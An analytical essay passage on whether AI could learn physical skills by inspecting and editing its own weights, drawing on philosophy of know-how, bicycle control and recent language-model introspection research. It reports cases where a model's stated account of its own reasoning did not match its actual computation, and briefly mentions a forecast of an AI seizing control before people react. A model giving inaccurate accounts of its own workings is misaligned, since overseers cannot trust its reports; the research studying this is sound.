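Kaj Sotala, who has written several papers on how far AI could surpass people, draws on psychological research in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* to argue that experts are people with good mental representations. These let them recognise a situation, know what to expect and see at once what to do, while a novice has to reason it out and often gets it wrong. People build these representations through practice, but without feedback they can keep repeating the same mistakes. Sotala cites a comparison of professions in which livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters perform well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists do not. He attributes much of the difference to the quality of their feedback.

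One of Gary Klein's examples shows what a machine might gain from a record of its own thinking. A fire lieutenant was fighting what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire when he felt that something was wrong and ordered his crew out. The floor then collapsed, because the main fire was in a basement he didn't know about. He attributed his decision to extrasensory perception until a later interview, when he worked out that the room had been too hot, the fire too quiet and the water less effective than it should have been. A machine with a log of its activations could in principle have found its reasons the same day, without relying on memory. But the log would not have taught it what kitchen fires are normally like, and the lieutenant needed that knowledge to sense that something was wrong.

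Sotala thinks AI could improve on people in two parts of expertise, simulation and pattern recognition. Such an AI would learn more from each experience, but it would not need to read its own computations to do so.

Sotala's other paper, *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, is closer to the unlocked-brain argument. It includes improving one's own algorithms and designing new mental modules among the advantages of self-improvement, but puts copying and the transfer of skills in a separate category, cooperation. Uploads, which are hypothetical computer copies of human brains, show why this distinction makes sense. If someone scanned a cyclist's brain and ran a thousand copies in suitable bodies, all of them could ride, but none could explain how any better than the original cyclist could.

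### Which advantages need self-understanding?

The unlocked-brain argument relies on at least five abilities that a digital system could have and a person doesn't. Yudkowsky and Sotala both list reading, copying and editing. Replaying a learning episode and running variants side by side follow from these, because a program that can save an exact copy of a network can also restart it from the same point or start several altered copies at once.

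| Ability | What it offers a learner | Does it need self-understanding? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | A full record of weights and activations during a ride | Not to make the record, but usually to learn a technique from it |
| Exact copying | The same skill in an identical machine | No |
| Editing | A direct change to part of a skill | Only if the edit has to be right without testing many others |
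| Replaying a learning episode | The same practice again with one thing changed | No, though interpreting the result takes some thought |
| Running variants side by side | Many versions of a skill, from which to keep the best | No |

Most cyclists can remember roughly when they learned to balance, but they cannot repeat the practice with one fall left out. A machine can do this by restoring the weights it had just before it learned, then repeating the practice with the same random numbers but without one ride. If it no longer learns the skill, that ride mattered. This kind of replay can reveal a good deal about how the skill developed, even before anyone can interpret the weights.

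Most of the entries in this table do not depend on premise 3. The argument can therefore easily seem stronger than it is, because copying and large-scale trial and error are useful even though neither involves a machine understanding itself.

### The backwards bicycle

In 2015 Destin Sandlin, an engineer who makes the video series *Smarter Every Day*, showed his attempts to ride a bicycle whose wheel turned right when he turned the handlebars left. He knew exactly what was different about it, but he needed about eight months of practice, at about five minutes a day, to learn to ride it. His young son learned in about two weeks. When Sandlin went back to an ordinary bicycle, he couldn't ride that either, and the old skill came back only after about 20 minutes of trying.

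Cook's two-neuron controller would fail on this bicycle too. Suppose it is going straight and tips 2 degrees to the right. The second neuron pushes the handlebars to the right, which on an ordinary bicycle steers the wheels back under the rider. Here the front wheel turns left, so the bicycle tips further to the right, the neuron pushes harder, and the bicycle crashes. With access to the controller, the repair is one line:

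new handlebar torque = −1 × old handlebar torque

In Cook's equation, this reverses both *c*₂, which responds to the lean, and *c*₃, which responds to how fast the lean is changing. If only *c*₂ were reversed, the *c*₃ term would make each wobble worse instead of damping it. The first neuron stays as it is, because a bicycle leaning to the right still turns right. The machine can also keep the old version for ordinary bicycles and switch between the two without the 20 minutes Sandlin needed.

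This is easy because the controller is small enough to read at a glance, its variables have names (lean, heading and torque), and the fault is known and is in one place, between the handlebars and the wheel. If the steering instead responded a quarter of a second late, changing a sign would not fix it. A large trained network would also be harder to correct, because no single weight would be labelled "steering direction".

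Network size matters least for this fault, because even a large network has labelled outputs. An engineer could reverse the steering command of Fahmi and colleagues' robot without looking at any weights, but might also have to reverse the steering signals among the policy's inputs.

Sandlin already understood the problem, so more insight into the bicycle would hardly have helped him. He lacked write access, a way to get a simple correction into the part of his brain that steers. The machine doesn't need to understand anything. Cook's network has three constants, so there are only eight combinations of plus and minus signs, and a program could try each one on a short ride and keep whichever sent the bicycle where it should go.

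Guessing stops working as networks grow, because a thousand weights have so many possible sign combinations that the number has 302 digits. But gradient descent can train far larger networks without guessing, and the backwards bicycle is too simple to test whether self-understanding could do better than gradient descent.

### A few insights or many details?

In the 2008 AI-foom debate on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson thought this unlikely because he believed that ability consists mostly of many particular pieces of knowledge, with big general insights playing only a small part. He sided with the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, who had written EURISKO, a program that modified its own rules of thumb. Lenat then turned to Cyc, an enormous hand-built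 store of common-sense knowledge, because he had concluded that a lack of knowledge was the main reason programs learned slowly. If Hanson and Lenat were right, a machine that read itself would find thousands of small improvements to make and very few large ones.

Yudkowsky had drawn a different lesson from EURISKO, which he considered a partial success. In his 2002 paper, he complained that researchers had treated it as a failed theory and that even Cyc had apparently dropped its ideas. Still, his view of details was closer to Hanson's than their debate might suggest. In the same paper, he attacked the search for a single principle behind intelligence as "physics envy" and expected the human mind to contain "an intimidatingly huge number of simple functional optimizations." But he argued that machines are good at details. Software that optimises code may do worse than an expert on one short,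 critical passage, but it never gets bored, so it can put far more effort into the rest. He expected an advanced AI to apply the same sustained effort to the higher levels of its own design.

If a machine already contains the details of a physical skill, it can copy them exactly, however many there are. Otherwise, more time won't supply them, and someone has to take measurements, as Fahmi and colleagues did when they dropped their robot. Yudkowsky points out that 750 megabytes of DNA are enough to specify a system that learns and reasons. That suggests a learner can have a compact design, but a person still has to learn to ride a bicycle.

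Bicycle balance is a good example for Yudkowsky's side, because one insight (control the lean) replaced thousands of practice rides. But the example may be unusually favorable. Tying a shoelace, which bends differently every time, has no obvious equivalent insight.

People sympathetic to seed AI also saw a problem with neural networks. An early version of the seed AI entry on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, said that neural networks "may have a much harder time" improving themselves than systems built for it. Editors later removed that sentence, and the newer entry says instead that neural networks and similar methods have not given machines the ability to understand their own programming. This is a serious concession, because robots such as Fahmi and colleagues' now learn to move using neural networks. A seed AI would be easy to inspect because its designers had given its parts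 clear purposes, but training doesn't give a network's parts clear purposes unless somebody makes it do so.

One reply, given in the early entry, is that any sufficiently intelligent being could work out how to improve itself. That may well be true, but then the improvement would come mostly from the AI's general intelligence, and an equally intelligent outsider with the same access could do just as well. A clever AI might also ignore its own weights and write a new controller from the physics of bicycles, which could be quicker but would be ordinary engineering rather than self-inspection.

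### Why the dispute matters for forecasts

Forecasters disagree about how quickly AI could become powerful. In his paper on superintelligence, Sotala contrasts a sudden leap, in which an AI takes control before anyone can react, with gradual development over many decades. A commentary on Sotala's work published by IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technology, calls the claim that AIs could have decisive advantages over people the "Decisive Advantage Thesis", and explains how much of the debate depends on it. Physical skill is important here because an AI that can only write software still needs people to build its computers, repair its power supply and carry things. If it can learn manual skills by studying itself, people may have very little time to notice what is happening and respond. They have longer if it has to practise each skill on real machines in real time.

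Some sceptics reply that the world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much. According to Sotala, they argue that errors accumulate, so predicting further ahead can take exponentially more measurement. He answers that even if these limits exist, people may be far from reaching them.

A bicycle shows how the limit works and how a rider gets around it. If nobody steers, a small lean grows roughly in proportion to

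e^(*t*√(*g*/*h*))

where *t* is the time in seconds, and *g* and *h* are the same as in the formula for balance. With the centre of mass 1 metre above the ground, the lean grows by about 37 percent in a tenth of a second and about 12,000-fold in three seconds (the formula stops applying once the lean is large, but by then the bicycle is on the ground). Nobody could measure the starting lean well enough to plan a whole ride in advance. A controller that checks the lean ten times a second only has to deal with the 37 percent. For skills like this, then, the limits of prediction are not much of a barrier, and a fast machine with good sensors can do well without seeing far ahead.

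Much of the possible speed-up doesn't depend on self-understanding. Suppose a skill takes 1,000 hours of practice. One robot working day and night would need about six weeks. A hundred robots that pooled their experience could learn it in ten hours if the practice divided evenly, and every other robot of the same design could then receive a copy of the skill. The number of robots, the similarity of their bodies and the accuracy of their simulators are therefore better guides to how fast AI could gain physical skills than whether any robot understands itself. Self-understanding would make the most difference to a machine that has no similar robots to learn from and no accurate simulator, such as a Mars rover with a jammed wheel, which has only one body and can't risk many failed attempts.

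## Is a complete description of a skill enough to have it?

Premise 4 of the unlocked-brain argument is that an AI can reproduce whatever it understands. To test it separately, suppose the other premises are true and an AI has a complete, correct account of how some skill works. It still has to turn that account into the skill. People often can't do this. For example, a beginner can't ride a bicycle just by trying to follow Polanyi's rule. This may be only because people are slow and clumsy, or it may be that no description is ever enough for anyone. Philosophers have approached this question through a debate about what know-how is and a thought experiment about a scientist who has never seen colour.

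### Ryle's regress

Ryle attacked what he called the "intellectualist legend", the view that knowing how to do something amounts to knowing facts. His most famous objection is a regress, in which every step of an explanation needs another step of the same kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with three assumptions:

1. Anyone who does something uses their knowledge of how to do it.
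2. This knowledge is knowledge of some fact.
3. To use a fact, a person has to contemplate it.

Suppose a cyclist starts to tip over and recovers. By the first two assumptions, she uses her knowledge of a fact, such as that she should steer in the direction she is tipping. By the third, she has to contemplate that fact. But contemplating is also something she does, so she needs to know how to do it, which requires knowing and contemplating a second fact, and so on without end. She could therefore never recover. People do ride bicycles, so at least one assumption must be false, and the argument is meant to count against the second.

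In 2001 the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the second assumption by restricting the first. They argued that only intentional actions require know-how, so a clown needs it to tumble on purpose but a clumsy person doesn't need it to trip. Contemplating a fact is often unintentional, as when a driver brakes at a red light without first deciding to think about the light. If they are right, the regress stops almost at once. Carl Ginet had already rejected the third assumption in 1975, pointing out that people turn a doorknob and walk out of a room without formulating any proposition about doors.

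Ryle had another version, adapted from Lewis Carroll, that applies more directly to computers. A student understands the premises of an argument but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds the statement that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The student accepts this too, but still can't see that the conclusion follows. More statements won't help, because the student lacks the ability to draw the conclusion.

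A file of riding instructions has the same problem. Adding instructions for following the instructions will not make the file do anything. Computers get around this because a processor is built to carry out certain basic operations and doesn't have to look up how. So the regress doesn't rule out turning a description into a skill, as long as some part of the system can act on the description without needing a further description.

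*Problems with Intellectualism* criticises Stanley for using automatic mechanisms to end the regress in this way, and argues that the result does not adequately explain skilful action. This objection has some merit, because if an automatic mechanism makes all the fine adjustments that keep a bicycle up, it seems odd to attribute the riding to knowledge of a fact. But the objection affects what counts as know-how more than it affects premise 4, which only requires that the robot end up able to ride.

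### Facts in a practical form

Stanley and Williamson still had to explain the pupil who knows that a swimmer's way of swimming would work for the pupil too, but who would sink. They answer that the pupil knows the right fact, but that knowing how to swim requires grasping it under a "practical mode of presentation", which is different from watching someone swim and thinking "that way".

The philosopher Ephraim Glick describes a case that is closer to self-inspection. A skilled swimmer loses her memory and forgets how to swim, although her body is as capable as before. She then watches a recording of herself swimming the previous day and learns that this is how she can swim. She would still drown if someone threw her into a pool, even though she has an accurate record of her own success and a body that could repeat it. A log of a robot's activations would contain far more detail than a recording,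 but a robot that had only read the log would be in much the same position.

Carlotta Pavese models practical modes of presentation on computer programs, in response to critics who complain that these modes are obscure or assume the know-how they are supposed to explain. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations that a particular system can execute, and combines them in ways the system can also execute. A system that represents a task this way can do every part of it, and therefore the whole task.

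If Pavese is right, the same description can be practical for one reader and useless to another. A robot with a lean sensor and a motor on its handlebars can perform every operation in Cook's two equations, but a child can't apply four newton-metres of torque on request, let alone several times a second. This fits Collins's view that people can't ride by Polanyi's rule because of human limits.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* gives a reply from Ryle's followers. Even if someone entertains a fact under a practical mode, one can still ask whether they do so properly and under the correct mode, and the regress starts again. A machine that stores one controller for ordinary bicycles and another for backwards ones does need a way to choose between them. But another automatic mechanism can make that choice, such as a brief test of which way the bicycle turns,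 so the reply seems to show that the machine would be more complicated but not impossible.

A description can also be in a form that can't directly control movement. Levy (2017), whom the encyclopedia discusses, argues that the representations people use to control movement are not made of concepts. An AI might likewise have a true account of its bicycle-riding policy in terms of lean and heading, but its motors could not use that account until something translated it into commands.

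The traditional alternative is that knowing how to do something is having the ability to do it. *Abilities and Know-How Attributions* (2012) defends this view with qualifications. The two sides may disagree about a robot that has a working controller for riding a bicycle but no motor to turn the handlebars. Stanley and Williamson can say that the robot knows how to ride, while a defender of the ability view has to say what kind of ability it still has. But both sides can agree that an AI that has only read a full description of cycling doesn't yet know how to cycle.

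### Mary and the ability hypothesis

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a neuroscientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour vision from books and a black-and-white screen. One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn what it is like to see red. If she does, her complete physical knowledge left something out. Jackson concluded that physicalism, the doctrine that the world is entirely physical (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*), is false.

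Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis proposed the "ability hypothesis", that Mary gains abilities rather than a new fact. She can now recognise, imagine and remember red. On this view, her textbooks were complete but could not give her these abilities, just as a perfect cycling manual could include every fact about cycling and still leave the reader unable to ride.

One objection is that someone looking at a precise shade of red knows what it looks like, yet may be unable to pick it out from similar shades a minute later. Knowing what a colour is like therefore seems to involve more than being able to recognise it. This is a reasonable objection to the hypothesis as an account of experience. But Mary does gain some abilities when she leaves the room, and premise 4 depends only on whether she could have gained them by studying.

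Daniel Dennett thought Mary could deduce what red looks like before seeing it. *Sweet Dreams* (2005) returns to his alternative ending to the story, in which Mary's captors try to trick her by showing her a bright blue banana. She spots the trick immediately because she has already worked out how blue and yellow things would affect her nervous system and what she would think as a result. Dennett jokes that her deduction of what red would look like took 4,765 steps. He adds that a few words are enough to tell someone who has never seen a triangle what to expect, and asks why a few billion words could not do the same for red.

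Nobody has such a proof, so the blue banana example shows only that Jackson needs to argue for his ending. Dennett reimagined Mary as a robot to explain how she might do it.

### RoboMary

RoboMary is a "Mark 19" robot with everything it needs for colour vision except colour cameras. Hers are black-and-white. All Mark 19s store colours using the same code, which has about a million shades. RoboMary prepares for colour as follows:

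1. She studies the colour vision of other Mark 19s, including how they respond internally to coloured objects.
2. She writes software that adds colour to her camera images. When she looks at a ripe banana, the software looks up the usual number for its colour and puts that number in the right pixels.
3. She compares the numbers in her registers, the parts of her memory that briefly hold colours, with those of other Mark 19s looking at the same things. Where they differ, she corrects her software.
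4. Engineers install her colour cameras, and she turns the software off. She notices no difference, and has to check that the new cameras are really there.

An obvious objection is that RoboMary cheats by giving herself colour experiences before she is supposed to have any. Dennett therefore describes Locked RoboMary, whose registers accept only shades of grey. A security system that she cannot break removes any colour she tries to add, so she can't see or even imagine red.

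She gets around this by using spare memory to build a complete model of herself without the lock. She looks at a tomato and records her resulting internal state, state A, across thousands of settings. She then works out the state the model would end up in if it saw the same tomato in red, which is state B. She lists the differences between the two and changes herself to match B. Dennett defines state B as the state that an experience of red would normally leave behind, with all the resulting abilities, and not as the experience itself. She therefore isn't surprised when engineers unlock her colour system.

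Dennett compares this to Swamp Mary. Lightning happens to rearrange her brain into exactly the state that seeing a red rose would have produced, so she can recognise red straight away although she has never seen it. The change didn't depend on a description of colour vision, so a system can acquire an ability without anyone understanding it, provided that something makes the right change. Locked RoboMary makes the same kind of change deliberately.

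But Locked RoboMary's method works only because she can still write to every part of her mind except her colour registers. If the security system covered her whole mind, she could build a perfect model and describe state B in full, but she would remain in state A.

### From seeing red to riding a bicycle

The same method could work for a physical skill. A robot that had never ridden a bicycle could model itself and the bicycle, work out the state its controller would be in after learning to ride, and put its real controller into that state. It could then ride on its first attempt.

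Learning to cycle this way is harder than RoboMary's task, partly because a Mark 19 needs only one look at a tomato to enter state B, while a beginner needs more than one ride to become a cyclist. The model would have to go through the whole process of learning, including the falls, before there was a final state to copy, and that process would still be practice, as rehearsal in a simulator is.

RoboMary also has a simple standard of correctness, because her colour code is right if it matches the code of other Mark 19s. A steering rule has to fit a body and the world it moves in. The formula for balance gives the steering that holds a small lean steady:

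degrees of steering per degree of lean ≈ *gL*/*v*²

Here *L* is the distance between the wheels, and *g* and *v* are again gravity and speed. A bicycle with wheels 1 metre apart, travelling at 3 metres per second, needs about 1.1 degrees of steering for each degree of lean, so a controller that steers 1.5 degrees can catch a fall. If a robot copies this controller perfectly and installs it on a cargo bicycle with wheels 1.5 metres apart, the bicycle falls over at the same speed because it needs more than 1.6 degrees.

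Dennett avoids this kind of problem by stipulating that RoboMary knows all the physical facts. That is fair in a reply to Jackson, who gave Mary the same knowledge. A real robot has to get these facts by measurement, and its model of itself will be wrong wherever its measurements are wrong.

### Did RoboMary work it out?

The philosopher Torin Alter accepts that someone could know what red is like without having seen it, but denies in *Phenomenal Knowledge Without Experience* that this damages Jackson's argument. As Mandik (2008) explains the objection in *Swamp Mary's revenge*, Jackson needs to claim only that nobody can deduce what red is like from physical facts. Swamp Mary deduces nothing. RoboMary reasons a lot, but she gets the final result by putting herself into a new state, which isn't deduction either.

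Dennett replied, in a passage that Mandik quotes, that Alter's objection relies on "an improbable and extravagant distinction" between pure deduction and other ways of enlightening oneself. For physical skills the distinction seems ordinary, because a system can be good at working out what a controller should be but have no means of installing it. Even so, the objection does little to weaken premise 4, since a robot that installs a correct controller can ride whether or not it deduced anything.

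Kiymaz (2021) defends Jackson by arguing that nobody has yet given an intelligible account of how Mary could deduce what colours are like. By contrast, engineers can start from the equations of a bicycle's motion, calculate what steering will keep it upright and build a controller that steers it that way. One can therefore accept Kiymaz's argument about colour and still think that a description of balance can be enough to produce a rider.

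Beaton (2005) also criticizes Dennett in *What RoboDennett still doesn't know*, and thinks the flaw in the RoboMary argument is fundamental to functionalism, roughly the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays. For Beaton, the case depends on whether Dennett is right that nothing settles what a subjective experience really is. If something does settle it, RoboMary might react to red exactly as other robots do and still be missing something. This is a serious problem for an argument about experience, but if a robot stays upright on every road and recovers from every push, it is hard to see what part of the skill of cycling it could be missing.

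Beaton (2009), in *Qualia and Introspection*, discusses how facts about H2O molecules explain the behaviour of water. Anyone who has mastered both sets of concepts can see that the molecules must behave like water, but Beaton notes that this mastery is practical and requires experience. Similarly, an AI with a full account of its own weights might need some experience of falling and recovering before it could recognise that a group of weights served to stop falls. If so, it would need practice to understand the description.

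### Knowing the change without being able to make it

People are in a worse position than Locked RoboMary. *The Logic of Qualia* (McDermott, 2014) proposes that the brain represents colours by something like numbers, or levels of neural activity, that people cannot access directly. They can tell two shades apart but can't look up the values that differ between them. Even if a scanner gave Mary every value, she couldn't enter new ones. A being could therefore understand its own mechanism perfectly and still be unable to change it.

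Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *mAIry's room*, works through this possibility with artificial learners. He first imagines two agents that can each see the other's rewards as well as their own. They learn by comparing the reward they predicted with the one they got, and they pass any error back to their estimates of earlier situations, in shrinking amounts:

change in estimate = α × (actual reward − predicted reward) × λ^*k*

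The learning rate α sets the size of the changes, *k* is the number of steps back, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes changes smaller for older situations.

Suppose the agents are robots on bicycles, α is 0.1 and λ is 0.5. The first robot expects a reward of 0, falls off and gets −10. Its estimate drops by 1 for the situation just before the fall, by 0.5 for the one before that, and by 0.25 for the one earlier still, so it will now try to avoid all three. The second robot sees the same −10, but as information about the first robot. Unless this changes what it predicts for itself, its estimates stay the same. Both robots have the same information about the fall, but the learning rule automatically updates only the first robot's estimates.

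Armstrong then describes mAIry, an AI version of Mary that stores its knowledge in the weights of a neural network and has never seen purple. It knows that a particular node in its network will activate when it sees purple. It can find this node, predict exactly what would activate it, and predict how the network's weights will change when the node first activates.

If mAIry can modify itself fully, it activates the node and makes the weight changes in advance. When it later sees a purple flower, nothing new happens. If its powers are more limited, it might trigger lower-level neurons that lead to similar changes, which Armstrong compares to self-hypnosis. If it cannot modify itself at all, the flower activates the node for the first time and the changes spread through the network. Armstrong calls this mAIry's "wow" moment, which mAIry predicted in every detail but could not cause early or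 prevent.

In his example, he assumes that mAIry can already predict the weight changes. This may be a short calculation for a single glimpse of purple, but for a skill that takes thousands of attempts, the obvious way to predict the final weights is to train a copy of the network. The AI's prediction would then be correct mostly because the copy had practised.

An AI that puts its description of the skill into a separate program doesn't need write access to its own weights, but it still needs write access to something that controls the bicycle.

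The one-weight steering network from the beginning is a simple test case. Before training, its weight is 1, so it responds to a 2-degree lean by steering 2 degrees instead of 6. An AI that can read this weight and knows the right correction can work out that the weight should be 3. With only read access, it will keep steering by 2 degrees while correctly predicting that training would raise this to 6. With write access, it can change the weight to 3 and steer correctly from the next sensor reading onwards, without any training. But write access would let it store any other number just as easily. It chose 3 because it already knew that a 2-degree lean needs 6 degrees of steering, which it could not have learned by reading the weight.

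## Do today's AI models know how they do what they do?

Write access is only useful to an AI that knows what to write, so it matters how much AI systems know about the skills they already have. Language models are convenient to test because people can ask them how they do things. Researchers at Anthropic asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

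The researchers had also traced the activations behind the answer and found a different method. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two processes that ran in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate within 5 of the true sum is enough to pick out 95.

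Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of adding numbers without writing out the steps. Nothing in its training required its explanation to match its method. The resulting mismatch looks much like human tacit skill, since most of the cyclists Doyle questioned were also wrong about how they start a turn.

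Claude's explanations are only sometimes right. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, researchers found activations that matched the steps Claude wrote out. But it also claimed to have run a calculation for the cosine of a large number, and they found no evidence of it.

The addition case is good evidence that a network can perform a computation without understanding it. But Claude was relying on introspection, which means reporting on its own states without outside tools. It didn't have the record of its activations that the researchers were using, so the case doesn't rule out that a model with such a record could do better.

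### Information that does not reach the answer

Claude may have lacked usable information about how it was adding, or it may have had that information but been unable to use it in its answer. Some of the newest experiments show that the second problem occurs, at least with much simpler information.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the language model OLMo 3 nine numbered sentences to read. While it processed one of them, they added a large vector (a list of numbers) to its activations without changing the text. They then asked the model which sentence they had done this to. Guessing would be right 11.1 percent of the time. To check whether the information was available inside the model, they trained a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the answer directly from the activations.

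Early in the model's training, the probe picked the right sentence 98.3 percent of the time, while the model did no better than guessing. By the end, the probe scored 99.1 percent and the model 89.6 percent. The model's score depended heavily on the setup and fell to 37.7 percent when the researchers added the vector a few layers later.

Even before training, when the weights were random, a probe found the altered sentence 37.2 percent of the time. An untrained network has no insight into anything, so this information must be easy to obtain. The altered activations leave a trace in later ones. Rubin and colleagues therefore warn that a model can pass the test without any broader access to its own computation. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, also found that probes could recover information about such interventions when models' reports were unreliable.

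Knowing where somebody interfered is a long way from knowing how to add. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied something closer to a skill. They trained a language model to make choices for 100 fictional characters, including a Gregor Samsa who needed a washing machine. Each character had hidden preferences about five attributes, such as noise and price, and the right choice was the option with the higher score:

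score = *p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + … + *p*₅*x*₅

Each *x* is an attribute's position within its range, from 0 to 1, and each *p* is the weight the character puts on that attribute. Suppose Samsa's weights are −0.9 for noise and −0.3 for price, and he cares about nothing else. A quiet, expensive machine (0.2 for noise and 0.9 for price) scores −0.45. A noisy, cheap one (0.8 and 0.3) scores −0.81, so the model should choose the quiet one. The training data included the correct choices but not the weights or scores.

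In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to state each character's preferences, which they had not trained it to do. They measured agreement with correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. Fairly early in training, the model's choices matched the hidden preferences well (0.82), but its reports barely matched its choices (0.25). Later, these figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83. The model therefore learned to apply the preferences before it could describe them well.

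Atkinson and colleagues think this happened because the preferences moved to earlier layers. They switched off parts of what the model had learned and found that it stored the preferences five or six layers earlier once its reports became accurate. They suspect that the parts of the model that put things into words could only use information stored early enough. Results from a smaller model support this idea. It could not describe its preferences accurately when they trained all 40 layers, but did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

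This lends some support to the unlocked-brain argument, because it suggests that a skill can be tacit just because of where a network stores it, and that a designer can change that. The opposite seems to happen in people. Cook's riders could describe how they balanced because they had only just learned, whereas experienced cyclists mostly get it wrong.

But the training didn't help two smaller models, which learned to choose well but gave reports that tended to contradict their choices. The task was also easy to describe, because the researchers told the model which attributes mattered and it only had to supply five numbers. With Cook's bicycle controller, the hard part was discovering what to control.

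### Noticing an injected thought

Rubin and colleagues developed their test from earlier work at Anthropic. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether a model could notice and name a concept placed directly in its activations. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activations on the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activations on the same request with other words. He told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations and asked whether it noticed anything.

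A response counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identified the thought correctly. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models he tested, succeeded about 20 percent of the time when he injected the thought at the best strength and in the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Models that had only learned to predict text, without the further training that turns them into assistants, reported injections so often when there were none that they showed no real ability to detect them.

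In one of the failed trials, the model denied noticing anything after an injection of "ocean", then remarked that the ocean was calm. The concept influenced its words, but the model could not report this, much as people in Lee and Lishman's swinging room swayed while insisting that they had kept still.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (*Can LLMs Introspect?*, 2026) give a simpler explanation for the successes. In Lindsey's experiment, every injection made the model's state unusual, so a model that could only tell that something was odd would have given the same answers. They repeated the experiment with open models and added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had reproduced Lindsey's pattern often labelled these trials as injections. When the researchers offered "someone changed the prompt" as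 a third possible answer, the models still could not reliably distinguish prompt changes from injections.

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply that detecting an internal change is a form of introspective access, even if it works by detecting anomalies. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text and asked three small models to name the position or answer "none". On average, the models named the right position between 44 and 66 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Injecting random patterns of the same size did not work, so the models weren't just reacting to a large disturbance.

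Zou and colleagues also found some of the components that produce these reports. A group of 32 attention heads, which carry information from one place in a text to another, influenced whether a model reported a change, and one or two others influenced which position it named. When the researchers combined the first group's output from an injection in one place with the second group's output from an injection elsewhere, the model usually named the second place. This is a real mechanism for reporting on an internal state, but it is specialised and error-prone. The Llama model wrongly reported an injection in more than a third of trials without one.

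Even a signal that only means "something is odd" could help a learner, as it helped Klein's fire lieutenant. But the learner still has to work out what is wrong, and most of these models don't seem able to do that.

### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

An older test checks whether a model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outsider with the same evidence would lack. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict how it would behave in hypothetical situations. They then trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour and asked it to make the same predictions. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did, which suggests that it was using information the records did not contain.

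However, the models struggled to predict their behaviour on tasks with long outputs, such as writing a story, and training them to predict themselves didn't make them better at related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of themselves. The difficulty with long outputs is the bigger concern for physical skill, because a bicycle ride consists of thousands of small actions that each depend on the one before.

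Singh and colleagues set out a sceptical reading of the positive result, in which a model might predict its answer by privately running the computation that would produce it. Similarly, a cyclist can imagine a patch of ice and predict that she would put her foot down, without knowing anything about how she balances. The prediction would use privileged access but involve no understanding of the method.

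In other tests the advantage disappeared. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested 21 open models and found that their judgments about matters such as grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute over whether a model can tell its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. A model appeared to report its temperature correctly, but follow-up work showed that it was judging by the style of its text. It generally reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the setting was. A different model that read the same text could guess the temperature just as well.

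Newer tests have produced results more favourable to the models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of an answer helped other models predict what it would do next. For every family of models tested, the model's own explanations helped more than explanations from unrelated models that had given the same answer. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to the rules by which they choose their words, but that this ability does not carry over easily from one model or task to another. Of two surveys from late 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the evidence mixed, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks in favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

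All these tests are about what a model will do or say, but Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied the computation itself in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. Outside tools had already labelled thousands of patterns in the activations of a model called Llama-3.1-8B. A pattern might respond to the names of cities, for example. The researchers trained a copy of the model to take a pattern as input and describe what the pattern responded to, then tested the copy on patterns it had not been trained on.

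The copy scored 76.2 out of 100 for matching the existing labels. A method that used the model without this training scored 40.1, and one that reused the label of the most similar known pattern scored 58.5. Qwen3-8B, a model from a different family, scored 70.3 after the same kind of training. The gap was much wider for full activations, which contain many patterns at once, than for single patterns, at 49.7 to 21.1.

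This is probably weaker support than it first appears for premise 3, that an AI can understand what it can read. Two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B, which its developers had trained separately or trained further, described its patterns as well as its own copy did, with scores of about 77. A much larger relative did badly until Li and colleagues taught it how the smaller model's activations corresponded to its own, which raised its score from 63.9 to 74.1. The advantage therefore seems to come from having similar internal codes, which fits Minsky's point about differing internal codes and Yudkowsky's doubt that an AI has any special insight into itself.

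Similar codes would still let an AI learn to describe its own workings from relatively few examples, though somebody would first have to produce correct descriptions for it to learn from. Describing one pattern also falls far short of explaining a skill, which involves many patterns acting together.

### Neurofeedback for language models

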